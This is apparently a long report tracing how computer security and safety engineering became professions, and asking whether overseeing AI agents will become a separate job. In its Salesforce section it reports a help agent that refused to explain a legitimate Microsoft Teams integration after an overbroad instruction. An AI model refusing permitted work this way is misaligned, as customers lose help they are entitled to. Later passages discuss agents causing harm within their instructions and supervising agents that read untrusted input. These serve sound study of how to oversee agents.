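The best-known moment in this campaign for respectability came on 19 May 1998, when seven members of L0pht testified to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. They wore suits but agreed to appear only under their hacker names. One of them, Mudge, told the senators that any of the seven could bring down the internet with 30 minutes' work. His claim relied on a flaw in the system networks use to share routes for traffic. In Decipher's *Thirty Minutes or Less* (2025), another member recalled that L0pht had already reported the flaw to the manufacturers, who had fixed it before the hearing.

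Congress had held narrower hearings on computer security before this one, as the National Security Archive's *Cybersecurity* (2019) points out, though writers often call it the first. The hackers shared the session with Peter Neumann, an established expert. The committee's chairman said they would have to do something about the problem. Little followed, according to *A disaster foretold*, a 2015 newspaper account that calls the hearing a missed opportunity.

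The hearing helped the hackers' careers more than it improved the internet's security. News agencies carried the story nationwide, and L0pht was already selling software and consulting. That same year, the security expert Jeff Moss was charging $995 a ticket for a conference where hackers turned consultants met military officers and chief executives. "Now you can be into it and be paid," he said in the Los Angeles Times article *A Surprising New Disguise for Computer Hackers*. In 2000 L0pht merged with a new security company, @stake. The Parallax's *20 years on, L0pht hackers return to D.C. with dire warnings* reported that, twenty years after the hearing, Zatko was head of security at the payments firm Stripe and two other L0pht members had senior posts at Veracode and IBM.

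Some people doubted that this was progress. In 1999 the security researcher Marcus Ranum advised readers who saw a shocking new flaw in the news to check whether its discoverer also sold the fix. Some hackers agreed that disclosure mainly enriched security firms, and from 2002 a few of them broke into the systems of fellow hackers who had taken jobs at such firms. Companies could be hostile too. Hewlett-Packard threatened researchers with legal action in 2002 but backed down after its employees and others complained (PCWorld's *HP, Bug-Hunters Declare Truce*).

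Goerzen and Coleman raise a more lasting objection in *Hacking Security*, arguing that hackers lost much of their willingness to antagonize powerful companies when they became employees. Firms pay security staff to find technical flaws but seldom to question a profitable product that works as designed and still harms people. Wilensky had a similar worry about professionals in large organizations.

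### Names for flaws and notices for victims

As more people reported flaws, they needed a way to tell whether they were discussing the same one. Security products often used different names for a single flaw, so an administrator with two scanning tools could not easily compare their results. In 1999 MITRE launched a public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), that gives each flaw its own number. The Heartbleed flaw, for example, is CVE-2014-0160. An administrator can search for that number in a warning, a scanner's report and a software maker's list of fixes. The shared numbering also lets rival companies contribute to one record.

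A list of software flaws does not identify the companies that attackers have robbed. Citicorp could keep its break-in quiet in 1994 because no general law required it to notify anyone. California changed that for personal data with a law that took effect in July 2003. It required companies to tell residents when an unauthorized person acquired certain unencrypted data the companies held about them. Every other U.S. state eventually passed a similar law.

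These laws gave security managers a cost to present to the board. Hiding a breach can also lead to federal charges. In 2022 a jury convicted a former Uber security chief who had hidden one of obstructing a Federal Trade Commission investigation and concealing a felony. The state laws, however, may not require a company to report a near miss or an attack that exposed no personal data. CERIAS complains that organizations still conceal attacks and that the information they do share is often late or incomplete.

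### Buyers require qualified people

For its first ten years, employers could ignore the CISSP credential. It became harder to ignore when the US Defense Department issued Directive 8570 in 2004 and a detailed manual for it in 2005. These rules sorted security jobs into categories and levels, and required the people in them to hold a certification listed for their level. They covered contractors as well as the department's own staff, so a firm that wanted defence work needed certified employees. The CISSP was on the lists for senior technical, managerial and design posts.

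ISC2 was the first security certification body accredited under an international standard for organizations that certify people, according to its *Why CISSP Is the Gold Standard* (2024), and the CISSP gained that status in June 2004. A large buyer could therefore rely on an existing exam from an independently vetted organization instead of creating its own. The US Defense Department has since replaced its Directive 8570 with a broader framework, 8140, under which it approved the CISSP again in 2024.

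Payment card companies created demand for security work through their contracts with merchants. Their joint security standard, first published in 2004, applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card data. It requires measures such as access controls and regular testing, and large merchants generally need a formal assessment each year. A shop that wants to accept cards therefore has to pay for security work even if its managers see no need for it. Unlike the Defense Department's rule, the standard mostly regulates a company's systems and does not require each of its security staff to hold a certificate.

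ISC2 had certified more than 60,000 people in over 130 countries by 2009. The defence rule probably accounts for some of that growth but cannot account for all of it, since ISC2 had already opened offices in London and Hong Kong by 2002. By December 2025 the CISSP alone had 191,036 holders.

Britain has gone further towards making computer security a traditional profession. The UK Cyber Security Council, which has a royal charter, sets standards for the field and oversees the award of professional titles, including "chartered". Applicants have to show competence and commit to a code of ethics. The titles resemble those of chartered engineers, but they are not licenses, so a British company may hire a security specialist without one. In the United States, a National Research Council committee concluded in 2013 that the field was still too varied and fast-changing to professionalize as a whole.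 Computer security has many of the institutions of a profession, but most practitioners can work without belonging to any of them.

### Which forces led

Paid security jobs came first, at least in business. Ross, Lambert and Tipton had such jobs before they had a certificate, and people in these jobs built the association and wrote the examination. Degrees, the main textbook, the defence rule and chartered titles followed. Site reliability engineering developed in a similar order, as Google employed people in the role long before it published the book.

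Disasters mattered mostly because they raised the standing of specialists who were already doing the work. Citicorp could hire Katz because another bank had employed him to do a similar job, much as Google had employed Dickerson before he went to work on HealthCare.gov. Ross finds it ironic that "repeated incidents of information insecurity" won his profession its recognition. No single incident was enough. The Morris worm led to the creation of CERT within weeks, but academics kept dismissing the field for another ten years.

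The hackers' history is harder to fit into a single sequence of steps, because they built a reputation without a professional association or an examination. They were also lucky in their timing, as the dotcom boom and fears about the year 2000 raised demand for their skills, and government spending after the attacks of September 2001 raised it again. Goerzen and Coleman doubt that employers would have accepted the hackers as credible experts then without their public work in the 1990s. They are probably right, although the demand might have led employers to hire the hackers anyway.

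Outside demand came late, but it was the main reason a voluntary certificate became a job requirement. It would have been hard to predict early on, since most of ISC2's founders expected the number of certified professionals to peak at a few thousand.

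## How safety engineering became a profession

Safety engineers look for hazards and try to remove or control them before anyone gets hurt. The work developed separately in factories, weapons programmes and nuclear power plants. Outside demand for safety engineering came early, unlike demand for computer security, because insurers, the armed forces and regulators all had reasons to want fewer accidents.

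### The price of an accident

Accidents cost American employers little in the nineteenth century. An injured worker could sue, but courts usually rejected the claim if he had known of the risk, had been partly at fault or had been hurt by a colleague's mistake. According to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, surveys from about 1900 suggest that only half the families of workers killed on the job recovered anything, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

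On 25 March 1911 a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York trapped workers on the upper floors and killed 146 people. Some doors were locked, and others opened inwards, so the crowd pushing against them held them shut. The workers had 27 buckets of water to fight the fire, the fire escape collapsed, and the firefighters' ladders were too short to reach them. That October, 62 inspectors founded the United Society of Casualty Inspectors, which became the American Society of Safety Engineers (ASSE, now ASSP) in 1914. EHS Today's *A Century of Safety with ASSE* and the society itself both present its founding as a response to the fire.

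The fire can be only part of the explanation. The founders were already inspectors, and new laws were about to create more work for them. In May 1911 Wisconsin established a workers' compensation system, and nine more states passed similar laws that year. Under these laws an employer paid a fixed amount for an injury no matter who was at fault, usually through an insurer. As the laws spread, insurers hired more inspectors.

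Historians disagree about how much workers' compensation did for safety. Reformers had expected employers to remove hazards to earn lower premiums. MacLaury (1981), in *The job safety law of 1970*, argues that compensation achieved least in preventing accidents, because premiums were so low that a discount was hardly worth pursuing. Aldrich thinks that compensation and stricter liability laws started the long decline in accidents. A worker's death had once cost a railroad perhaps $200, but after a federal liability law of 1908 it cost $2,000. Large firms began to put guards on their machines and set up safety departments run by engineers.

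The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Aldrich agrees that small firms paid much the same premium whatever their safety record, so the laws had little effect on them. The Department of Labor's *Progressive Ideas* adds that insurers' inspectors helped employers remove hazards, even though the discounts were too small to matter. The laws probably did more to create paid safety jobs than to make the average employer careful.

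Accidents fell where firms took safety seriously. In the steel industry, deaths fell from 0.40 per million hours worked in 1910–1913 to 0.13 in 1937–1939. Safety departments were not the only cause of the wider improvement, since Aldrich also points to lower staff turnover and to electrification, which improved lighting and made transmitting power less dangerous.

Credentials came much later, after nine safety specialists became the first directors of the Board of Certified Safety Professionals in 1969, 58 years after the inspectors formed their society. A year later, Congress gave the federal government authority to set and enforce safety standards for most of the country's workers. The society grew from 8,000 members in 1964 to 15,500 in 1979, but the board's main certificate did not reach 10,000 holders until 2001, according to ISHN's *Number of certified safety pros surpasses 10,000*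 (2001).

About 23,800 people worked as health and safety engineers in the United States in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Health and Safety Engineers*. Most safety engineers still need no credential. Certification is voluntary, and entry-level engineers need no license. Experienced engineers may get one to sign off on projects and serve the public directly, and some states require one for fire protection engineers.

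### Missiles with no pilot to blame

Aircraft makers had long improved safety by flying an aircraft, waiting for an accident and fixing the cause, which engineers called "fly-fix-fly". In 1946 William Stieglitz argued in a paper that safety was a specialized subject, like aerodynamics, and that a manufacturer needed a group devoted to it. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) treats the paper as a landmark in system safety, the practice of analysing a whole system for hazards before anyone operates it.

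In the 1950s, each engineer on the Atlas and Titan missiles was responsible for the reliability of one component, and nobody was responsible for what happened when components interacted. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) reports that four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within eighteen months after the fleet became operational. The Air Force had typically blamed accidents on pilots, but it couldn't do that with missiles, which had no pilots. Investigators traced many of the early losses to design, operations and management.

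The Air Force took steps towards system safety before these explosions, which Leveson presents as a reason for it. It published its first system-wide safety specification in April 1962, and that autumn it made a safety programme part of the contract for its Minuteman missile. The four Atlas F accidents happened in 1963 and early 1964, according to the AAFM Newsletter, which covers the history of Air Force missiles. Earlier missile accidents may have prompted the 1962 measures, and the Atlas F explosions probably made other people more willing to follow them.

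Because of the contract, a company that wanted to build the missile had to employ people to analyse hazards. Those people soon organized. The International System Safety Society dates its founding to 1962 and says existing engineering societies were unreceptive to its founders' ideas. The University of Southern California began a master's programme in 1964 and developed courses in system safety from it. In July 1969 the Defense Department issued MIL-STD-882, a standard that applied the method to all the armed services.

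### A short hazard analysis

Under the standard, an analyst lists the hazards of a system and rates each one by how much harm it could do and how likely that harm is. The two ratings together give a level of risk. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a later version of MIL-STD-882, calls a hazard catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. A critical hazard could cause a permanent partial disability or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could cause an injury that loses a day's work or cost at least $100,000, and anything less is negligible.

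| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

For example, a crew at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California had loaded a Titan I missile with propellant and was lowering it back into its silo when the brake on the lift failed. The missile fell and exploded, though nobody was hurt. An analyst using today's categories would have rated such a fall as catastrophic, because it could kill the crew. If she expected a brake to fail at some point in the lift's life, she would have rated the probability "occasional" and the risk high. A second, independent brake might make a fall "remote" and lower the risk to serious. If engineers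 designed the missile to launch from inside the silo, it would need no lift and the hazard would disappear.

The standard ranks such remedies by effectiveness. The best is a design that eliminates the hazard, followed by a design that reduces it, then safety devices, then warnings. Training, written procedures, signs and protective equipment come last, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone against catastrophic or critical hazards. By this ranking, blocking the retailer's agents from changing bank details is a much stronger safeguard than having the overseer check each change.

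Engineers have no historical record from which to estimate how often a new program will fail, so for software the standard has them consider how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has. If a program could cause critical harm and nobody could step in to stop it, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. They can do less if a person or an independent device has time to intervene.

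Safety also differs from reliability, the concern of the engineers who keep websites running. Leveson's example is the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost even though every component worked as specified. It failed because of how the sensors on its landing legs interacted with the software that shut down its engines. An overseer who counted only malfunctions would miss an agent that caused harm while staying within its instructions.

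The evidence that system safety prevents accidents is suggestive. The Air Force handbook compares two Navy fighters with somewhat similar missions. The F-4, which had no formal safety programme, had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flight hours, while the F-14, which had such a programme, had 5.77. The handbook says that newer technology and different contractors probably explain part of the gap. Individual cases are more persuasive. A safety engineer on the PAVE LOW helicopter found that a radar circuit that lost voltage would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude without warning the pilot. The engineer knew that two other aircraft used the same system, and the military restricted low-level flights in all three until the fault was fixed.

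### Three Mile Island and the reactor operators

Reactor operators are the closest precedent for overseers of AI agents. Their job is to watch instruments while automatic systems do much of the work, and to recognize the rare occasions when they should intervene.

On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure but stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the system had signalled the valve to close. Another instrument seemed to show that there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and about half of the reactor's core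 melted.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had licensed these operators, but a presidential commission under John Kemeny judged their training greatly deficient. *TMI Lessons*, by Devanney, a blogger hostile to the NRC, argues that the training the NRC had approved was dangerously misleading. A similar valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made the same mistake but corrected it in time. Nobody passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

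The NRC responded with tougher training standards. An operator must now pass a written examination and an operating test, is licensed for a particular plant, and continues to rehearse emergencies on a simulator. Federal rules also require a licensed operator at the controls whenever a reactor is running. In Abbott's terms, operators have secure jurisdiction over the work.

Licensing operators still requires knowing what to teach them. The NRC's *Task IA2 Operating Personnel Training and Qualifications* notes that early research into what operators needed to know covered generic, routine operation. Each utility had to work out what its operators should do when something went wrong, although that was where the operators at Three Mile Island had failed.

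Reactor operators also have an advantage over overseers of agents. One crew runs one plant whose design may hardly change for decades, so a simulator can copy it closely. The retailer's overseer watches forty agents, and their supplier may replace the underlying model within months. Leveson observes that the nuclear industry introduced new technology slowly and could learn from experience, while missile engineers had to rely more on analysis because their designs were so new. Overseeing agents is similar work to operating a reactor, but the technology changes more like missiles did.

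### How nuclear plants came to inspect each other

In December 1979, following the Kemeny commission's recommendations, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that the plants fund. INPO sends teams that include experienced operators to review how plants are run, and it accredits the programmes that train plant staff. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, according to Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

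Companies accept this scrutiny because an accident at one plant would hurt them all. Another meltdown could turn the public against every reactor in the country. The federal Price-Anderson Act also makes reactor owners contribute when claims from an accident exceed the insurance of the plant at fault. Devanney adds that it would be almost impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. Rees credits the industry's self-regulation with surprising success, and the title of the book, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the shared risk that makes it work.

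INPO's own effect is hard to measure. Camacho notes that the country has not had a nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, but serious accidents were rare before 1979 too, and the NRC changed its own rules at the same time. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), by the watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of letting significant safety problems fester for years. Several nuclear startups are now balking at joining INPO.

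Companies that use AI agents have less reason than nuclear utilities to inspect one another. If one retailer's agents send refunds to the wrong people, its competitors lose nothing and may even gain customers. The companies that build the agents are more like the utilities, because a serious accident involving one company's model could lead to regulation of all of them.

### Reporting mistakes to someone who cannot punish them

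Airlines had learned how dangerous it was not to share a warning a few years before Three Mile Island. In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their airline, but there was no system for warning pilots elsewhere, according to NASA (2021).

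In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, invited people to report such incidents. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union said the agency that punished pilots could not also collect their reports, and proposed that NASA do it instead. James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator, fought within the bureaucracy to give strong immunity to people who filed reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, funded by the FAA and run by NASA.

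Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can send reports to NASA, which removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. Federal rules bar the FAA from using a report to punish anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it generally waives the penalty for someone who broke a rule inadvertently and reported it promptly. This protection goes further than that of a blameless postmortem, which protects an engineer only within her own company.

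The analysts who read the reports know aviation from experience. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* puts their combined total at more than 175,000 flight hours in over 90 types of aircraft. They receive too many reports to study each in equal depth: NASA (2017) counted 163,473 between January 2016 and September 2017, or nearly 7,800 a month. But they fully analyse every report in the most serious categories, such as near collisions in the air and loss of control.

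Voluntary reports cannot show how often something happens, because a rise in reports may mean only that more people are willing to write them. They are better at revealing hazards that nobody had noticed, and a single report may be enough to reveal one.

Immunity appeals to pilots because the FAA can suspend their licenses. An overseer of AI agents has no license to lose and is more likely to fear her employer or a lawsuit, so a reporting system for agent failures would have to protect her from those instead.

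### Disasters that created no profession

Many disasters do not create professions, although the Triangle fire and Three Mile Island may suggest that they do. An explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed 362 coal miners in 1907, and Congress responded by creating the Bureau of Mines, which did research but had no power to regulate. Six explosions in 1940 killed 276 men and led to federal inspection of mines. Another, at Farmington in 1968, killed 78 and led to a new safety law. Mine safety still did not become an entirely separate profession. The Bureau of Labor Statistics groups mine safety engineers with mining and geological engineers, so an existing occupation took on much of the work.

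Other disasters came after a profession had formed. The Air Force already had system safety engineers in 1965, when a fire in a Titan II silo killed 53 workers. Time's *Toll of a Titan* called it the worst accident in the history of American missiles. In 1991, eighty years after the Triangle fire, a fire at the Imperial Foods chicken plant in North Carolina killed 25 people, many of them behind locked doors.

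Between 1985 and 1987, faulty software in the Therac-25, a cancer treatment machine, contributed to massive radiation overdoses in six patients. No licensed profession of software safety followed, and a later American license for software engineers failed.

The inspectors' society began in 1911, the year of the Triangle fire, but it almost dissolved in 1918 because insurers and war industries had too few safety jobs to offer. It recovered as more states passed workers' compensation laws and insurers hired more inspectors.

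## The case that agent oversight will become its own profession

Srinivasan and Wei (2026) argue in *To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers* that companies running many AI agents need a new kind of manager, responsible for "how AI agents learn, collaborate, perform, and work safely alongside humans". They compare this "agent manager" with the product manager, who decides what a piece of software should do and coordinates the people who build it. Product managers emerged as software spread, and Srinivasan and Wei expect agent managers to emerge as agents spread.

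The daily work of overseeing agents would resemble supervising a human team. PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight* summarizes a proposal in which overseers would choose performance measures tied to business results, check the agents' output for errors and bias, audit decisions against company policy, and arrange retraining when performance drifts.

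Vivienne Wei has a commercial interest in the idea. She is chief operating officer of the platform on which Salesforce builds and sells its agents, according to Salesforce's *Vivienne Wei*, and customers will buy more agents if they believe somebody can control them. The comparison with product managers also supports the idea less than it may seem to, because product managers need no license and no professional body can bar them from practice. Agent managers who followed their example would have a discipline but not a profession in the full sense.

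### How Salesforce learned to manage an agent

Salesforce first tried the job on its own help website, where it launched an agent in autumn 2024 to answer customers' questions. Zachary Stauber, a senior director, was on the small team that launched it. According to Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team*, the team offered the agent to only 10% of signed-in customers in the first week and read all of the resulting conversations, which numbered fewer than 150.

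The agent made some odd mistakes. When customers mentioned "live chat", meaning the Salesforce product, it treated this as a request to talk to a person. It recommended a competitor's product to one customer, so the team told it not to discuss competitors. It then refused to explain how to connect Salesforce to Microsoft Teams, so the team replaced the ban with an instruction to act in Salesforce's best interest. When the agent cited release notes from 2018, the team blamed too many overlapping articles and deleted those that nobody had used for a year.

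Whoever fixed these problems had to know the products, the customers and how a model interprets instructions. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, has published a list of skills for a similar job, quoted in Ray Data Co's *Aaron Levie — “The Agent Deployer” Role JD (Apr 14, 2026)* (2026). Levie wants someone "relatively technical" who can map a business process, get the agent the right data, decide where people should step in, and retest the agent after any major change to the model.

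A few weeks after the launch, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, told the team it was being too conservative, and the team expanded the service faster. The team had the expertise, but Benioff decided how fast to expand. Ten months after its debut, the agent was handling 45,000 conversations a week and resolving about 85% of them. Salesforce does not report how many of the agent's answers were wrong.

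### Why agents might need their own managers

The first argument for a separate job is that agents can fail without crashing. A website that crashes produces errors that a monitoring program can count, but the help agent that refused the question about Microsoft Teams was running normally and following its instructions. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, writes in its description of Datadog's conference session *AgentOps* that agents' failures "look like bad judgment, not crashes". An agent's performance can also decline because the business around it has changed, even if nobody has changed the agent.

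People in existing jobs may each see only part of such a failure. Sogeti Labs, part of a technology consultancy, imagines an agent that approves a refund that breaks a subtle policy. The business complains, the IT department does nothing and the data scientists search the logs, but none of them is responsible for whether the agent makes good refund decisions. Sogeti's proposed agent manager would be responsible for those decisions, much as a sales manager is responsible for a sales target. She would study the failures, adjust the agent's limits, and decide when to give it more or less freedom.

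Srinivasan and Wei call this lack of a responsible person an accountability gap. Better models may not close it. Levie said in an interview that when an agent does damage, "you are not going to be able to blame Anthropic" (quoted in Horses for Sources' *Stop treating enterprise AI like a Silicon Valley startup*). A company can correct an agent or switch it off, but customers and courts will still want a person to answer for the damage.

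This is the most persuasive part of the case, because it doesn't depend on agents remaining unreliable. But it shows only that somebody must be accountable, which doesn't have to be a full-time job. Osmani (2026), in *Own the Outer Loop*, also argues that only people can bear the consequences of a decision, and concludes that the engineers who release agents' work should answer for it.

Advocates therefore need to justify creating a job instead of adding a duty to existing ones. Their best argument is that a company can recruit, train and promote people more easily for a job than for an unnamed duty. Most companies teach employees to get more out of AI but not how to lead it, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). A senior title can also bring resources. Steve Katz's appointment at Citicorp came with a "blank check" to build a security department.

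Job titles mean little, however, unless money and authority come with them. The advertising group WPP had 55,000 job titles for roughly 100,000 employees until it sorted most of its staff into 600 types of role, according to Grainger (2026), in *AI is rewriting the rules of job titles*.

### What employers are advertising

Employers have begun to advertise such jobs but have not settled on a name. Levie wrote of an "agent deployer and manager" in April 2026 and by June spoke of an "agent operator". Salesforce uses "agent manager", which its August advertisement, *Sr. Help Agent Manager, Slack & Trailhead* (2026), calls "a newly defined role". The recruitment site Weekday advertises for an "agentic ops engineer", who would look after the agents that several software teams use.

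| | Senior help agent manager (Salesforce) | Agentic ops engineer (Weekday) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Improve the rate at which the agent resolves support cases, plan new skills for it, analyse its errors | Monitor agents' output across three teams, maintain shared prompts, take on-call requests for help |
| Experience | Six years in a field such as product management, service delivery or software | Five years of software engineering |
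| Base pay | $143,400 to $216,900 a year | Not stated |
| Authority | Responsible for the resolution rate, but relies on product and engineering teams for new skills | "cross-cutting influence, not authority" |

Both are skilled, full-time jobs, and the Salesforce one pays well. But they draw on different occupations, so someone qualified for one might not get an interview for the other. Salesforce models its agent managers on the people who run human support teams, while the ops engineer would ideally have a background in site reliability engineering or a similar field.

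Neither employer mentions the power to stop an agent. Salesforce's measure of success could discourage its managers from stopping one. Its launch team thought handing a customer to a human was often the right outcome, but the new manager has to improve the agent's ability to resolve cases without human help. If the online retailer judged its overseer the same way, she could improve her score by letting agents issue $400 refunds without asking her.

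Salesforce has at least created more than one such post. It used the same description of the role in an advertisement for a job in Mexico City, *Senior Agent Manager, Agentforce & Data 360* (2026). It also assigns agent managers to its other product lines.

Elsewhere, employers seem keener to hire people who redesign work around agents. *Human-AI collaboration hiring accelerates as industries redesign work* (Gibson, 2026) lists jobs that the research firm GlobalData found in the second quarter of 2026. Most are for directors, vice-presidents and designers. The insurer Chubb, for example, wanted a vice-president to define which work employees would keep and which they would delegate to agents. That person might decide what an agent may do, but would probably not read its logs.

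### Why the totals mislead

Levie expects companies to create between 500,000 and a million jobs for agent operators. The best counts of job advertisements so far give this forecast little support. Using data from the labour-market firm Lightcast, Hatton and Lowney counted more than 86,000 job postings that mentioned agentic AI skills in 2025 (*Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*). Their median salary was $153,000, compared with $125,000 for all IT postings. The share of all postings that mention such skills rose from 0.06% in 2024 to 0.23% in 2025, according to Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index*.

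Most of those 86,000 jobs involve building agents rather than overseeing them. Software developers, machine learning engineers and other technical occupations dominate, and Hatton and Lowney describe entirely new titles such as "AI orchestrator" as the exception. The pattern was the same for AI generally in the first quarter of 2026, when specialist AI occupations made up 0.3% of postings and only 7% of what Lightcast counts as AI adoption. The other 93% came from existing occupations that had added AI skills.

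Counting keywords can exaggerate the number of new jobs even more. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found AI in the advertised titles of 822 kinds of job in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, up from 159 in 2023. It counted a kind of job only if at least five postings had AI in the title. Many of these were old jobs with new labels, such as "Physical Therapist (AI Documentation)" and "Real Estate Agent – AI Lead System Included". A careless search for "AI" and "agent" would count the second as a job with AI agents.

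Searching the full text of advertisements is riskier still. Salesforce's advertisement opens by describing the company as a place where "humans with agents drive customer success together". If Salesforce uses the same paragraph in advertisements for lawyers, a keyword search will count those advertisements too.

A bank or hospital that only uses agents may not need the same new jobs as a company that sells AI. Levie says AI has created 13 new job categories at Box, including one for people who evaluate models, according to PYMNTS's *Meet the Jobs That Didn't Exist Before AI* (2026). But he also says Box has to hire more people because it sells AI to customers.

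Levie himself wrote in April that every team would probably need at least one person to manage its agents, but that this might be "an existing person repositioned". A million people could therefore do this work without a million new posts, just as many offices have a fire warden whose main job is something else.

### Manifestos, conferences and who pays for them

Several groups have tried to write a founding text for people who work with agents. The *Open Manifesto for AI Agents Touching Production Systems*, which cabincrew-dev (2025) posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, has the most widely applicable advice. One of its six principles is that something outside an agent should supervise it if the agent handles untrusted input, has access to sensitive systems and makes changes. The retailer's refund agents do all three when they read customers' messages, look up orders and pay out money.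 An overseer could use this rule to decide which agents to watch most closely. However, the manifesto is still a draft, and another, the *AI Agents Manifesto*, invites readers to be the first to sign.

Vendors wrote most of the more polished texts. An industry consortium published *The Industrial AI Agent Manifesto* (van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, 2026), but its lead author works for XMPro, which sells software for industrial agents. The AWS session presents eight tenets of "AgentOps", which it defines as a discipline for running agents on AWS with Datadog's monitoring products. *12 Factor Agents* (Dex, 2025) draws on conversations with company founders and experience with many of the available tools, but its advice is for people who build agents.

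None of these texts does for overseers what Google's book did for reliability engineers. It may be too early for such a text, since Google's book drew on thirteen years of work and Salesforce's help agent is about two years old.

Practitioners have more of a say in the new associations, though vendors lead those too. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which develops open technical standards for agents, had 190 members in May 2026, all of them organizations. An AWS executive chairs its board (Salivio (2026), in *Agentic AI foundation names David Nalley as Board Chair*). That same month the foundation adopted the MLOps Community, a group of engineers and data scientists who share their experience of running AI systems, as its user community (Gilbert (2026), in *Welcome to AAIF*). Its members are the nearest equivalent to the people who attended the first SREcon, though they had been running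 machine learning systems for years before agents became common.

Conferences are plentiful, and AI Engineer (2026) scheduled 562 sessions over four days for its World's Fair in San Francisco, some on tracks reserved for sponsors. At a smaller event run by LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, DeVries (2026), in *Production is the New Prototype*, noticed that people had moved from asking whether agents could work to asking how to operate them reliably. DeVries, whose firm advises companies on such projects, thought the change was real and not just marketing. People evidently want to learn from each other about operating agents, but most attendees at these events are engineers and may see oversight as part of engineering. Training firms also already sell certificates, including one from Certiprof for "AI agent managers".

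### Webmasters and prompt engineers

Sceptics can point to earlier technology jobs that appeared quickly and then faded. In the 1990s a webmaster might have run a company's web server, designed its pages and answered its email. As websites grew, employers divided this work among developers, designers, editors and administrators. Prompt engineers, who specialize in wording instructions for AI models, were prominent for a shorter time. Some employers still advertise for them, but the skill is more often part of a larger job, such as agentic ops engineer, which includes maintaining a library of prompts.

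Sogeti replies that companies will still need agent managers as AI improves, because companies can give agents more freedom faster than they can oversee them. Levie argues that a company needs someone to keep repairing its agents' instructions, because a new model can break instructions that worked with the old one. Levie's argument is weaker than Sogeti's, because later models may cope better with old instructions, and Salesforce's team got better results when it replaced a detailed rule with a general one. If the job consisted mainly of rewording instructions, it could disappear as the prompt engineer's job did.

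The webmaster is a harder precedent for advocates to answer. That work lasted and grew, but it split into separate jobs because each part required different knowledge. Agent oversight could split the same way, with security teams setting permissions, reliability engineers handling outages and support managers judging the quality of answers. Advocates have to show that one person needs to be responsible for all of it, and that doing so takes most of that person's time.

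Hatton and Lowney think agents are equally likely to create a new occupation or to change existing jobs without creating one. Their precedents are social media, which was a skill within marketing jobs before "social media manager" became an occupation, and email, which changed office work without creating a job of "email writer". The outcomes may have differed because a company has one public account that somebody must run on everyone's behalf, whereas each employee has an inbox. A developer can look after their own coding agent, much like an inbox. The retailer's forty refund agents are more like the public account, so a separate job is more likely to form around agents like those.

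## The case that existing jobs will absorb agent oversight

The retailer may need somebody to oversee its forty refund agents, but that work may not require a new occupation. Specialists such as reliability and security engineers could extend their fields to cover agents. Or nearly every employee could learn to oversee a few agents, much as office workers learned to use spreadsheets.

### Specialists who already run the systems

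Matt Zelesko, who leads Google's site reliability engineers, expects his own field to adapt. In a 2026 interview, Google's *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, he describes a shift from "human-centric work to human-supervised work" as agents write more code and change live systems faster. His engineers are already deciding what to delegate. Agents can investigate an outage fairly freely, because investigating doesn't change the system. Zelesko wants a person involved in repairs and allows agents to make only a few kinds of change.

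He thinks that any future with agents will still need reliability experts, but that they should become generalists. Google has already moved its services onto shared tools, so an engineer who supports YouTube can also support Workspace, its office software. He also expects engineers to spend much less time on call. They could use some of the time this frees to look for risks in a design before a person or an agent writes the code.

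The interviewer worries that engineers who rarely repair anything will lose the intuition they need when an agent can't solve a problem. Zelesko replies that AI can teach them how the systems work. That only partly answers the worry, since engineers will most need the intuition when the AI has failed. Google's existing practice of rehearsing past outages would probably help more.

*AI in SRE*, by Malesevic and Heiser, describes how Google is fitting agents into its existing rules. Each agent must comply with the same policies as other systems and has its own identity, with assigned roles and permissions. During an outage, agents summarize discussions and draft the postmortem within engineers' existing incident process. But these agents do reliability engineers' own work, which the engineers know how to judge. The engineers may not be able to judge agents' work in other fields, such as deciding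 whether a customer deserves a refund.

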